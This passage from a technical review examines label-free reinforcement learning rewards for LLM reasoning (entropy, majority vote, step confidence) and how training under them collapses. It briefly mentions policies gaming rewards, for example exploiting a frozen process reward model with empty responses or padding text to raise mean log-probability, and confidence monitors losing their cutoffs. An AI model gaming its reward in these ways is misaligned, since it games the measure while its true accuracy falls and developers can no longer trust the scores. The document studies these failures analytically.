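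With the smallest Qwen2.5 model, learning only from correct traces raised MATH-500 accuracy from 29.8% to 39.8%, and learning from wrong traces as well raised it to 50.2%. Entropy alone could not have produced these gains, because separating correct traces from wrong ones requires reference answers.

### Confident mistakes

Concentrating on uncertain tokens leaves confident errors largely uncorrected. For example, the 80/20 mask would almost certainly exclude the position of the confident "cancel" in 15/54 because its entropy is so low. It would do so even on the rare occasion when the model samples a better alternative there and reaches 5/18. The ordinary update would strongly reinforce that alternative, because 1 − p is 0.98 for a token with a probability of 0.02. *Which Tokens Matter?* (2026) raises the related objection that selection rules based on a single signal don't combine the model's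 uncertainty with the probability of the token it chose.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond High-Entropy Exploration*, make use of confident text instead. Their method, LESS, gives high-entropy tokens their usual advantage and looks for runs of at least five low-entropy tokens that recur in different traces for the same problem:

- If a segment appears only in correct traces, its advantage is multiplied by the share of correct traces that contain it.
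- If it appears only in wrong traces, its advantage is multiplied by the share of wrong traces that contain it.
- If it appears in both, its advantage is 0.

Suppose 12 of 16 traces for 15/54 are wrong, and nine of those contain the same confident sentence about canceling the 5s. Each wrong trace has an advantage of −0.58. The tokens in that sentence get 9/12 of this, or −0.43, whereas the 80/20 mask would give them 0.

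LESS beat both GRPO and the 80/20 mask on average across six mathematics benchmarks.

| Model | GRPO | 80/20 mask | LESS |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 37.8% | 38.6% | 41.1% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 45.9% | 46.0% | 47.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 40.9% | 41.8% | 42.9% |

These results are consistent with the failure of training on the lowest-entropy 80% of tokens. That experiment reinforced all kinds of confident text and dropped the uncertain tokens, while LESS keeps the uncertain tokens and excludes confident segments that right and wrong traces share. LESS improves on the mask by a modest 1.1 to 2.5 points, and Chen and colleagues tested it only on Qwen2.5 models.

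LESS also scores a segment only by the final answers of the traces that contain it, so it could reward the invalid cancellation in 16/64.

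## Reinforcement learning rewarded by step confidence or agreement alone

The methods in the previous section used known answers to decide which traces to reward or penalize. Without known answers, the reward must also come from the model's own output.

### Rewarding confidence or the majority answer

The simplest option is to reward confidence. Prabhudesai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Maximizing Confidence Alone Improves Reasoning*, introduced RENT, whose reward is the negative of a trace's mean token entropy:

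reward = −(1/T) Σ H(t)

Here T is the number of tokens and H(t) is the entropy at token t. If one trace averages 0.2 nats per token and another 0.4, their rewards are −0.2 and −0.4, so GRPO makes the first more likely and the second less likely.

TTRL, introduced earlier, instead rewards traces that match the majority answer. The model usually trains on the test problems themselves, without their answers.

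The table shows the accuracy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after training with each reward. Prabhudesai and colleagues trained and tested on the same problems, except on GSM8K, which has a separate training set. They also trained the model only to put its answer in the expected format.

| Reward | GSM8K | MATH-500 | AMC | AIME 2024 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 78.0% | 76.2% | 42.3% | 11.0% | 34.2% |
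| Correct format only | 91.1% | 77.4% | 45.8% | 13.9% | 35.7% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 92.9% | 82.2% | 52.1% | 17.2% | 36.1% |
| Low entropy (RENT) | 90.0% | 82.3% | 50.1% | 27.0% | 36.8% |

Learning the format explains all of RENT's gain on GSM8K. RENT clearly beat the format reward on the harder mathematics sets, although a chart in the same paper lists RENT's MATH-500 score as 79.1%, which would reduce its lead there from five points to two. RENT and TTRL had similar scores on every set except AIME, where RENT led by ten points, or about three problems.

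RENT's reward covers the whole trace, but Prabhudesai and colleagues found that confidence in the last few tokens correlated most strongly with accuracy, while confidence in the opening tokens was nearly unrelated to it. The useful part of the signal therefore seems to be confidence in the conclusion, which gives little information about any particular step.

### Rewarding traces that settle on their answer early

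CoVo, from Zhang and colleagues, computes its reward from consistency and volatility, the two measures described earlier. Consistency is the share of a trace's states (prefixes) that are closest to the trace's own answer. Volatility is the position of the last state that is closer to a rival answer, divided by the number of states.

Take the faulty solution to the apple problem, which ends in 13 instead of 37. If each answer is a single token, its distance is just the negative log of its probability, and the distances might look like this:

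| State | Distance to 13 (own answer) | Distance to 37 |
|---|---|---|
| 0: problem only | 1.61 | 0.51 |
| 1: after "40 − 15 = 25" | 1.90 | 0.36 |
| 2: after "25 − 12 = 13" | 0.22 | 2.30 |

The trace's own answer is nearest only in the last state, so its consistency is 1/3. The last state where 37 is nearest is state 1, so the trace's volatility is also 1/3. A correct trace where 37 is nearest in every state has a consistency of 1 and a volatility of 0.

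CoVo then groups the traces by final answer and gives every trace in a group the same reward. In one version, the reward is the group's average of consistency minus volatility. The main version treats each trace as a vector whose length is its consistency and whose angle, in radians, is its volatility. The reward is the length of the vectors' sum divided by the number of traces.

Suppose a second trace also ends in 13 but goes wrong in its first step, so its consistency is 2/3 and its volatility is 0. The simple version gives both traces (0 + 0.67)/2 = 0.33, and the arrow version gives them 0.49. Traces ending in 37 get 1 in both versions, even if there are fewer of them.

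Zhang and colleagues say that the two versions respond to volatility the same way, but the formula doesn't support this. An arrow's length doesn't depend on its angle, so volatility has no effect if an answer has only one trace or if all its traces are equally volatile. It lowers the reward only when the traces differ in volatility, and then only slightly. In the example, ignoring volatility would give 0.50 instead of 0.49.

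CoVo also adds a "curiosity" reward for steps the model considered unlikely, to keep the traces varied. This works against the kind of confidence that RENT rewards.

On MATH-500, volatility averaged 0.27 for correct responses and 0.82 for incorrect ones. Part of this gap probably reflects how often the model gives each answer. Its most common answer is likely to be the nearest one from the first steps of reasoning, so traces that reach it will tend to score well on both consistency and volatility. The figures therefore don't show how much CoVo adds to majority voting.

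### Changing the vote or the updates

*Beyond Majority Voting* (Wang, Wang et al., 2025) introduces SCOPE, which keeps TTRL's reward but changes how the vote chooses the answer. SCOPE averages DeepConf's token confidence within each paragraph-like step, then averages across steps and weights each trace's vote by the result. Short steps therefore count as much as long ones. If a trace has a 100-token step with a confidence of 18 and a 10-token step with a confidence of 12, the average over tokens is 17.5, but the average over steps is 15.

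SCOPE also divides the 64 responses to each problem into subgroups, each with its own pseudo-label. To choose each label, it draws 32 of the 64 responses at random, with replacement, and takes a weighted vote. It varies the subgroup size by problem to balance agreement with the labels against variety among the labels.

Subgroups matter most when the vote is close. Suppose 55% of the responses give a wrong answer, 45% give the correct one, and all have equal weight. A vote among 32 random responses then picks the correct answer about 29% of the time. Under TTRL, correct traces would get no reward. With many subgroups of this size, about 29% of correct traces and 71% of wrong traces would get a reward of 1. Training would still favor the wrong answer, but less strongly.

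Although SCOPE measures step-level confidence, its reward depends only on the final answer. In one example, a model trained with TTRL calculated that a walker had spent −24 minutes in a coffee shop, dropped the minus sign and reached the correct total of 204 minutes. The SCOPE-trained model solved the same problem properly. But if 204 was the pseudo-label, SCOPE's reward would also have given the faulty trace full credit.

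*SPINE* (Wu, George and colleagues, 2025) keeps the majority vote but, like the 80/20 mask, updates only high-entropy tokens. It splits each trace's tokens into a low-entropy and a high-entropy group, placing the cutoff where the two groups differ most, whereas the 80/20 mask keeps a fixed fifth of the tokens.

SPINE then keeps the entropy of the selected tokens within a band:

upper limit = median entropy of the selected tokens

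lower limit = median − 1.48 × (median distance from the median)

In the apple trace, the five most uncertain tokens had entropies of 0.67, 0.82, 0.94, 1.09 and 1.10. The band would run from 0.72 to 0.94. Training would lower entropy at "Then" and the first "so", and raise it at the wrong minus sign. Because the upper limit is the median, nearly half of the selected tokens are usually above it. The band therefore partly resembles RENT applied to the most uncertain tokens.

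### Rewarding similar steps

iReasoner, from Sunil, Venmathimaran and Kavitha (2026), in *IREASONER*, comes closest to rewarding the steps themselves. It trains a model that reads images, using 2,500 images without questions or answers. One copy of the model, the proposer, writes a question about an image, and another, the solver, answers it five times in numbered steps. The solver's reward has two parts:

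- The answer reward rises with the share of the five traces that give the same answer, with a penalty for excessive length.
- The step reward compares each step with the average of the steps at the same position in the majority-answer traces. It uses cosine similarity, gives early steps more weight, and shrinks when the majority is small.

The step reward starts with no weight and rises to as much as 70% of the total.

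This reward can distinguish between two traces with the same answer, which TTRL and CoVo's main reward can't, but its comparison is crude. It represents each step by the average of its token embeddings, which ignores their order. "40 − 15 = 25" and "25 − 15 = 40" would therefore get the same vector if they split into the same tokens, although only the first is correct. Each trace in the majority group is also compared with an average that includes the trace itself, which raises its score. Two traces whose steps have a similarity of 0.6 would each score 0.89 against their average.

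Like other rewards for shared reasoning, this one can also favor a common mistake, such as canceling the 6s in 16/64.

### How much remains over a plain answer reward

All four methods improved accuracy more than a plain reward for matching answers did, but the plain reward alone accounts for most of the improvement. The table shows average accuracy over each study's benchmarks. The plain reward is TTRL for every method except iReasoner, where it is iReasoner's own answer reward without the step term.

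| Method and model | Start | Plain answer reward | Full method | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoVo, Llama-3.2-3B | 41.8% | 45.3% | 45.6% | +0.3 |
| CoVo, Qwen2.5-3B | 51.8% | 54.4% | 55.0% | +0.6 |
| CoVo, Qwen2.5-7B | 62.1% | 63.5% | 64.0% | +0.5 |
| SCOPE, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 17.5% | 37.0% | 41.4% | +4.4 |
| SCOPE, Qwen3-1.7B | 33.9% | 41.9% | 44.0% | +2.1 |
| SCOPE, Llama-3.1-8B | 18.7% | 26.4% | 28.2% | +1.8 |
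| SCOPE, Qwen3-8B | 47.6% | 58.2% | 62.2% | +4.0 |
| SPINE, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 18.3% | 39.6% | 45.1% | +5.5 |
| SPINE, Qwen3-1.7B | 34.8% | 52.9% | 58.0% | +5.2 |
| SPINE, Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 21.0% | 25.1% | 27.9% | +2.8 |
| iReasoner, Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 65.3% | 66.5% | 66.8% | +0.3 |

The plain reward accounts for 60% to 91% of the total gain, depending on the row. The differences in the last column aren't comparable between methods, because the SCOPE and SPINE studies ran TTRL differently. SCOPE's experiments used 64 responses per problem in training and averaged over 16 sampled answers in testing, while SPINE's used eight responses in training and a single greedy answer in testing. On AMC with Qwen3-1.7B, plain TTRL scored 56.6% in the SPINE study, higher than the 53.5% reported for the full SCOPE method.

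CoVo trained for one pass over the problems in Open-Reasoner-Zero, a mathematics training set, with 16 traces per problem. On MATH-500 it beat TTRL by one or two problems out of 500 for each model. Zhang and colleagues emphasize that CoVo matched training with known answers. Qwen2.5-7B scored 78.4% with CoVo and 78.2% with GRPO and known answers, but it also scored 78.2% with TTRL. Known answers gave no advantage over TTRL on MATH-500 in this setup, so the result can't show that CoVo's step signal is a good substitute for them.

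### Removing the step term

Sunil and colleagues ran the cleanest ablation in iReasoner, testing each part of the reward separately on eight benchmarks after 2,500 training steps. The answer reward alone raised average accuracy by 1.2 points, the step reward alone by 0.2, and the two together by 1.5. Adding the step reward raised accuracy on six benchmarks, by up to 1.2 points on MathVerse, a set of visual mathematics problems, but lowered it by 0.9 points on ChartQA and 0.7 on MathVista. Similarity between steps therefore seems to add a little information, but not enough to replace agreement on answers.

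Wang and colleagues separated SCOPE's two changes on AIME:

| Reward | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AIME 2025 | Qwen3-8B, AIME 2024 | Same model, AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TTRL | 16.5% | 9.9% | 47.1% | 27.4% |
| Confidence weighting only | 16.7% | 11.1% | 47.9% | 26.9% |
| Subgroups only | 20.4% | 11.8% | 47.7% | 28.4% |
| Both | 22.5% | 14.9% | 52.7% | 31.0% |

Weighting the vote by step confidence changed accuracy by −0.5 to +1.2 points, less than half a problem. This fits the DeepConf results, where weighting without filtering added almost nothing. Confidence appears more useful with subgroups, where it added 2.1 to 5.0 points. The interaction could be real, since subgroup votes are often close enough for small differences in weight to matter. But five points is only one and a half problems, and training runs can easily differ by that much.

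SCOPE's advantage over TTRL disappeared when Wang and colleagues weighted each trace by the confidence of its least confident 10% instead of its average confidence across steps.

SPINE's ablation covers AIME 2025, AMC and MathVision, a set of mathematics problems with diagrams. TTRL raised average accuracy from 18.3% to 35.3%. Updating only the top 20% of tokens by entropy raised it to 36.9%, and the adaptive cutoff raised it to 38.6%. Adding the entropy band raised it to 42.2%, so the band contributed slightly more than the choice of tokens.

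Wu and colleagues did not report a control for this ablation that updated a random subset of tokens of the same size. That control matters because, with known answers, training on a random half of the tokens had worked as well as training on all of them. Some of SPINE's advantage may also come from TTRL getting worse, since Wu and colleagues saw TTRL's responses get shorter and its accuracy fall during training (discussed in the next section).

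CoVo's ablation doesn't isolate the step term. With the curiosity reward alone, Llama-3.2-3B fell to 46.2% on MATH-500, below its starting score of 47.0%, so the improvement clearly comes from the consistency and volatility term. But a majority reward might produce the same improvement. Combining TTRL's majority reward with the curiosity reward would show what the intermediate states add.

### When the majority is wrong

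Zhang and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both argue that looking inside traces makes a model less likely to reinforce a wrong majority. SPINE and iReasoner can't prevent such reinforcement, because both use the majority answer to decide what to reward. If that answer is wrong, SPINE discourages the uncertain tokens in correct traces, and iReasoner rewards steps that resemble the majority's mistaken ones. Both groups acknowledge the problem. Sunil and colleagues report that iReasoner's majority answer was right about 76% of the time early in training and 93% near the end. This suggests that wrong majorities were fairly uncommon in their setup, but they don't report the same figures for the answer reward alone, so it's unclear whether the step term made wrong majorities rarer.

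SCOPE can select a minority answer as the pseudo-label, but only if the traces behind it are confident enough to make up for their smaller number. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, the pseudo-labels were correct 25.4% of the time with TTRL, 29.6% with single-group SCOPE and 30.7% with the full method. They report the full method's gain over TTRL as 20.8%, a relative improvement equal to 5.3 percentage points.

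Even that improvement may come from a more accurate model rather than a better voting rule. Each method produced labels from its own partly trained model, and a more accurate model will produce more accurate labels under any voting rule. Applying both rules to the same responses would separate the two effects.

Of the four, only CoVo has a reward that doesn't depend directly on how many traces share an answer. It can therefore favor a minority answer, as in the apple example, where the model leans toward 37 until it makes the mistake. But it fails when the model leans toward the wrong answer from the start, as it might with 15/54. CoVo's small gains over TTRL suggest that it either rarely favors a minority answer or is often wrong when it does.

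### Using known answers to filter shared steps

Filtering out traces with wrong answers before looking for agreement avoids the wrong-majority problem, but it requires known answers. In *ConsensusBench*, Yan, Tan and colleagues (2026) collected correct solutions from five models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, and kept only problems with at least three correct solutions. GPT-5.2 then extracted the intermediate conclusions the solutions shared, such as a formula or a value. When simplifying 15/54, for example, a shared conclusion might be that both numbers are divisible by 3. Without the filter, the solutions could instead share an error, such as cancelling the 5s.

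During training, a program checks what share of these conclusions appears in each new trace. Yan and colleagues tried three ways of combining this share with the usual reward for a correct answer: averaging the two, taking the larger, and training first on the conclusions and then on the answers. They trained Qwen3 base models with 4 and 8 billion parameters on 3,870 problems, using both GRPO and DAPO.

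Accuracy on MATH-500 was higher than with rewards for correct answers alone in ten of the 12 combinations, with differences from −2.8 to +8.2 points. The largest gains on MATH-500 came from the method that trained on conclusions first, but that method also lowered the 4-billion-parameter model's GSM8K accuracy from 92.1% to 83.0% under GRPO. These results support rewarding intermediate conclusions more strongly than the label-free studies do, though some of the benefit may come from learning what stronger models wrote.

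The filter removes traces with wrong answers, not wrong steps, so canceling the 6s in 16/64 could still end up among the shared conclusions.

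## What long training does to self-generated rewards

Self-generated rewards often improve a model at first and then make it worse. He and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on DAPO-17k, a set of about 17,000 mathematics problems, and rewarded traces whose answers matched the majority answer. Early in training, the model did at least as well on three competition sets as a model trained with known answers. Later, its traces matched the majority increasingly often while its accuracy fell. This pattern, in which the self-generated reward stays high or rises while true accuracy falls, is called *collapse*.

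He and colleagues varied the sampling temperature, the mini-batch size, the number of traces per problem and the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Training eventually collapsed under nearly every setting. The most stable combination lasted about 1,000 updates, or four passes over the problems. They conclude that collapse is inevitable and that the settings affect only when it happens. That goes a little beyond their evidence, because a small reasoning model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 did not collapse during its run.

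### What collapse looks like in the text

The table shows how five rewards failed when He and colleagues used them to train the same model.

| Reward | What happened |
|---|---|
| Majority answer | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass over the problems |
| Self-certainty | Slow decline, no collapse within one pass over the problems |
| Total probability of the trace | Short, confident answers |
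| Mean log-probability | Repetitive text |
| Low mean token entropy | Repetitive text |

Total probability favors short answers because it mostly reflects a trace's length. He et al. suggest averaging the log-probabilities to fix this, but that average is one of the two rewards that led to repetition. Averaging removes the length bias but rewards padding. If a 100-token solution has an average negative log-probability of 0.30 nats per token and the model adds 300 tokens of repeated text at 0.01 nats each, the average drops to 0.08, which raises the reward.

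Majority rewards ignore wording and length, so the text may look normal while the answers converge. In the extreme case, the model gives the same answer to every problem, as Ding (2026) notes in *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement*. *On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* describes a run that trained Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct on AIME 2025. Agreement among the model's traces approached 100%, although the majority answer was almost never correct, and accuracy fell from 0.8% to zero.

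The same paper reports accuracy at the end of training instead of at the best checkpoint, which makes collapse easier to see. Across 30 combinations of model and test set, 11 runs collapsed with RENT's entropy reward and 3 with TTRL's majority reward. These counts leave out some severe losses that the paper does not mark as collapses. For example, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct's accuracy on mathematics questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test, fell from 39.5% to 10.9% with TTRL and to 5.2% with RENT.

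### Which models last longer

He and colleagues found large differences between starting models. When trained with majority rewards, Llama-3.1-8B failed within 40 updates and Qwen2.5-1.5B within 200. A Llama version first trained on worked examples improved for a while before it collapsed. For the distilled reasoning model, the share of majority rewards that were correct stayed above 80% throughout.

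One proposal is to use the time to collapse to predict which models will benefit most from training with known answers. The *Model Collapse Step* is the update at which fewer than 1% of the majority rewards match the rewards that known answers would give. Across seven models, it ranged from 14 to 195 updates, and models that collapsed later gained more on AIME 2024 from training with known answers. The test used 5.6 times fewer tokens than training all seven models that way.

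He et al. say the test needs no known answers, but their definition requires comparing the rewards with known answers. The sample is also small and falls into two clusters. Three models collapsed by update 22, and four lasted until at least update 112. The difference between these clusters could account for much of the correlation.

Experiments on single problems fit the sharpening theory described earlier. The researchers trained the model on 25 MATH-500 problems, one at a time, with mean log-probability as the reward. The model's most likely solution went from wrong to right on two problems and from right to wrong on one. On the other 22, the model just became more confident.

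Sharpening on one problem can still change the answer to another. In six further runs, each on a problem where the highest-reward trace was usually wrong, the model began to solve two problems outside the training set, but both had already gone from wrong to right in earlier runs that trained on them directly. These results don't show how often such spread helps.

### Why more training problems can cause collapse

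Training on fewer problems made collapse less likely. He et al. trained on sets of 32 to 16,384 problems, giving each run 600 updates of 32 problems. Runs with up to 128 problems stayed stable, and runs with 512 or more collapsed. Repetition can't be the cause of the collapse, because the model saw each problem 600 times in the smallest set, which stayed stable, and barely more than once in the largest, which collapsed. The policy's KL divergence from the starting model was about twice as large with 512 problems as with 32.

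Training can stay stable without the model learning correct answers. In one run, the researchers chose 32 problems on which the majority answer was wrong. After 100 updates, the majority answer was still wrong on all 32, yet accuracy on AIME 2024 and AMC had risen. Training on a small set can still collapse, as the AIME 2025 run above did with only 30 problems.

Ding explains the effect of dataset size with a simple model. Each problem has two possible answers, + and −, and the policy's preference on problem i is

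z(i) = u(i) + λv

u(i) is specific to that problem, v is a parameter that all problems share, and λ is the strength of the sharing. A positive z means + is more likely. In a language model, v could be a preference for short answers or for a particular number.

Suppose half the problems lean toward + and half toward −. Majority rewards strengthen each preference, and the effects on v cancel. If random sampling then moves v slightly toward +, problems that lean toward + push v harder in that direction and the others push back less, so v moves further. This feedback lasts only while the problems are undecided, and with three traces per problem it stops once the preferred answer has a probability above about 79%.

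The number of problems matters because each u(i) gets only its own problem's share of the updates, while v gets a contribution from every problem. With more problems, each one stays undecided for longer, which gives the shift in v more time to grow. Collapse becomes likely above a critical number of problems:

N ≈ log(1/δ) / (λ²G)

Here δ is the size of the initial random shift, and G is smaller when the model starts out more confident. In simulations with λ = 0.1 and an initial probability of 62% for each preferred answer, the threshold was about 536 problems. Above it, accuracy fell from 80% to 50% while the majority reward rose to almost 1. The similarity to the threshold He and colleagues found means little, because Ding chose λ instead of measuring it in a language model.

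Ding then trained small Transformers, the type of network behind most language models, to judge which of two groups of three digits had the larger sum. None of the 168 runs collapsed with a design that removed the shared direction. When Ding added a strong shared bias back, 335 of 336 runs collapsed. This is good evidence for the mechanism in small networks, but Ding did not test pretrained language models.

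Predicting collapse in advance was much harder. Ding measured each network before training and simulated what would happen. The simulation correctly predicted whether most runs would collapse for 71% of the 154 combinations of network, settings and dataset size. Always predicting collapse would have been right for 73%. The simulation ranked individual runs well, with an AUROC of 0.87, mostly because it distinguished the networks with no shared direction from the others. But its average predicted probability of collapse was 46%, while 71% of the runs collapsed. One network that it gave almost no chance of collapse collapsed in 17 of 42 runs. Part of the error arose because training changed how strongly the problems affected one another.

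Shared parameters can also spread correct reasoning across problems. Wilson and colleagues found that wrong majority answers on held-out problems became correct about three times as often as they would from resampling alone.

### How correct answers disappear from the vote

Lin, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Mitigating the Correct-Answer Extinction Window in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, tracked the votes on individual problems during TTRL training. On MATH-500 problems where Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct got much worse or never succeeded, the correct answer won about 58% of the votes at the start of training and almost none by the last third. They call the early period, when the correct answer can still win, the *Correct-Answer Extinction Window*.

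The sharpening theorem can't explain these losses, because it assumes that each problem's majority answer never changes. Updates from other problems could explain them, as in Ding's model.

Lin and colleagues propose the *flip rate*, the share of problems whose majority answer changes from one update to the next, as a warning sign that can be measured without labels. The flip rate rose while answers were competing for the majority, then fell before accuracy did. When it was high, 41.1% of samples contained the correct answer, compared with 3.3% after it had fallen. But the flip rate also falls when a model settles on the right answer, so a low rate doesn't indicate whether the stable majority answers are correct.

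Across three models and two test sets, they report that 21.6% of problems "degraded" and 0.7% were "learned". This 31-to-1 ratio exaggerates the harm. A problem counts as degraded if its accuracy starts at 50% or more and falls by over 20 points, so a fall from 95% to 70% counts even though the correct answer still wins the majority vote. A problem counts as learned only if its accuracy rises from below 15% to at least 50%, so a rise from 30% to 90% doesn't count.

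The detailed figures are also hard to reconcile. On MATH-500, 53.8% of problems degraded for the Llama model, and accuracy on those problems fell by 63 points on average. That alone would lower overall accuracy by 34 points, and only the few learned problems improved on average. Yet Lin and colleagues report that overall accuracy rose from 43.9% to 52.1%. The accuracy figures may come from an earlier checkpoint.

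Their remedy, TTRL-Guard, reduces rewards while the majority answer is unstable, gives a small reward to minority answers with at least a quarter of the votes, and often skips problems where a once-contested vote has settled on one answer. Compared with TTRL, it raised average accuracy on four test sets from 24.1% to 29.2% for the Llama model, from 42.3% to 45.5% for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and from 57.6% to 59.7% for Qwen3-4B. SCOPE did slightly better on the Llama model, at 29.6%. TTRL-Guard may need new settings for each dataset, and it can't help much if correct answers are too rare at the start to compete with wrong ones.

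### Penalizing weak agreement and other remedies

Yu, Su and colleagues (2025), in *RESTRAIN*, change the majority reward in three ways:

- They treat every answer in the sample as a possible pseudo-label and give more weight to common ones.
- If fewer than three of 16 traces share the most common answer, every trace gets an advantage of −1, which makes all of them less likely.
- They give less weight to problems on which the starting model disagreed with itself.

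The table shows average accuracy on six test sets after they trained Qwen3-4B-Base on about 14,000 problems.

| Training | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 38.0% |
| Majority answer (TTRL) | 42.2% |
| RESTRAIN | 51.0% |
| RESTRAIN with only the majority answer as pseudo-label | 37.5% |
| RESTRAIN without the low-agreement penalty | 42.1% |
| RESTRAIN without problem weights | 47.7% |
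| RESTRAIN with the penalty doubled | 39.1% |
| RESTRAIN with the penalty below five matching traces | 43.0% |
| Known answers | 51.4% |

RESTRAIN avoided the early collapse that Yu and colleagues saw with TTRL, and its average score nearly matched that of training with known answers. The averages are close in large part because RESTRAIN led by seven points on one test of science and mathematics knowledge. It trailed by an average of about three points on the four mathematics sets.

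The gain is also sensitive to the settings. Doubling the penalty removed nearly all of it, and small changes to the agreement threshold removed most of it. Yu and colleagues compared these settings on the same six test sets, which have known answers. A developer without known answers would have trouble finding values that work.

*On the Reliability of Majority-Vote Pseudo-Labels in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning* tests a form of replay. When all the traces for a problem agree on an answer, the program saves them. If the majority answer later changes, the model trains on the saved traces instead. This raised Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's final accuracy on MATH-500 from 56.3% to 58.4%. However, replay also protects wrong answers if they were unanimous.

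Ding tried a bonus for keeping + and − equally common across problems. This stopped the networks from giving the same answer to every problem, but accuracy still fell to about chance because the answers began to follow another pattern unrelated to the task.

*PRISM* (2026) finds that entropy and self-certainty are unreliable over long training runs, and its remedy is to combine the policy's internal confidence with a process reward model (PRM). A PRM can supply information that the policy lacks, but if it was trained on step labels or known answers, the combined method still depends on them.

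He et al. had models check their own answers to Countdown puzzles, which ask for an arithmetic expression that equals a target number. Using these verdicts as rewards worked much better than using mean log-probability. The share of correct rewards dropped around update 200 but recovered. Countdown especially favors this method because checking an expression is far easier than finding one. A simple program could also check the expressions perfectly.

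### Whether confidence still drops at wrong steps

A monitor that flags low-confidence steps works only if the model remains less confident in wrong steps than in correct ones. Training could remove that difference, or it could preserve the difference but make the monitor's cutoff out of date. In the earlier example, entropy averages 0.30 for correct steps and 0.35 for wrong ones, with a standard deviation of 0.10. If training divides every step's entropy by ten, a cutoff of 0.45 no longer flags anything, but the AUROC is still 0.64 and a cutoff of 0.045 would flag the same steps as before. If training instead gives correct and wrong steps the same entropy distribution, the AUROC falls to 0.5 and no cutoff can do better than chance.

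He et al. found that rewards based on majority answers lowered entropy faster than rewards based on known answers, so a fixed cutoff is likely to become outdated. Their measurements don't separate right steps from wrong ones, so they don't show whether right steps still rank higher. The evidence on agreement is clearer. In the collapsed AIME 2025 run, nearly all traces for a problem ended in the same wrong answer, and continuations from their prefixes would probably agree too.

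Calibration, the match between confidence and accuracy, can also suffer even when the rewards are correct. *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025) reports that ordinary reinforcement learning with known answers makes calibration worse. In the paper's method, the model states its confidence and receives a penalty equal to the squared difference between that confidence and the outcome. A wrong answer receives a penalty of 0.81 at 90% confidence and 0.04 at 20%. This improved calibration, but it requires known answers. If majority answers were used instead, the model would learn to predict agreement rather than correctness.

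*Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) measures calibration after models train repeatedly on their own outputs, without reinforcement learning. It rescales confidence with a single temperature and reports the average gap between confidence and accuracy. After standard self-training of a 1.7-billion-parameter model, a temperature chosen before training still worked about as well as one refitted with labels (gaps of 0.090 and 0.089). When half the training data was reference data, the temperature chosen before training gave a gap of 0.192, compared with 0.078 after refitting with labels and 0.074 with a temperature chosen without labels. Rescaling can repair average confidence, but it does little to separate right steps from wrong ones if training has removed the difference in confidence between them. Testing whether training has removed it would require marking the first error in traces from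 several checkpoints and calculating the AUROC at each checkpoint.

### Frozen and live scorers

A *live* scorer changes with the policy, and a *frozen* one stays fixed. Yu and colleagues compared the two for RESTRAIN's problem weights. Training collapsed after about 100 updates when they recalculated the weights from the current policy, but accuracy kept improving when they used fixed weights from the starting model. Live weights were also worse than none, since training without problem weights didn't become unstable until about 1,500 updates.

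Updating a problem's weight as agreement changes creates a feedback loop, because training raises agreement on the problem and higher agreement then gives it more influence. Freezing the weight breaks the loop. These weights apply to whole problems, so the result is only indirect evidence about step scores.

Freezing the majority answers themselves helped much less. In the same study, majority answers fixed before training gave an average of 43.1%, compared with 42.2% for TTRL, which updates them during training. On a second training set, the fixed answers did slightly worse than TTRL (41.4% against 41.8%). A wrong answer fixed before training can't gain votes as training continues, but traces that reach it are still rewarded.

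A policy can also exploit a frozen PRM, as the empty responses and appended problems described earlier show. The PRM may also develop problems during its own training. When Gadetsky and colleagues gave their unsupervised PRM too little reward for spreading probability across possible error positions, its entropy fell almost to zero within 400 updates.

Frozen scorers can become outdated as well. *Process Reward Modeling with Reliability- and Conservatism-Aware Bayesian Belief* (2026) divides a PRM's error into two parts:

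score − success rate now = (score − success rate of the old policy) + (success rate of the old policy − success rate now)

Suppose a PRM gives a flawed step a score of 0.35. The policy that generated its training data recovered from that step 30% of the time, but the current policy has learned to recover 80% of the time. The total error is −0.45, with +0.05 from the PRM and −0.50 from the change in policy. Such a change affects PRMs that predict success more than it affects PRMs that judge whether a step is valid, because a flawed step is still invalid after the policy learns to recover from it.

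Confidence can also come from a frozen model. *Test-time Calibration Learning for Large Language Model Reasoning* (2026) describes passing a trained model's response through the original base model and combining the base model's token probabilities into a confidence score. Further training can't change the base model's probabilities for a given text, but it can teach the policy to write text that gets high probabilities. The base model may also give low probabilities to sound reasoning in an unfamiliar style and high probabilities to mistakes it would make itself, such as canceling the 5s in 15/54.
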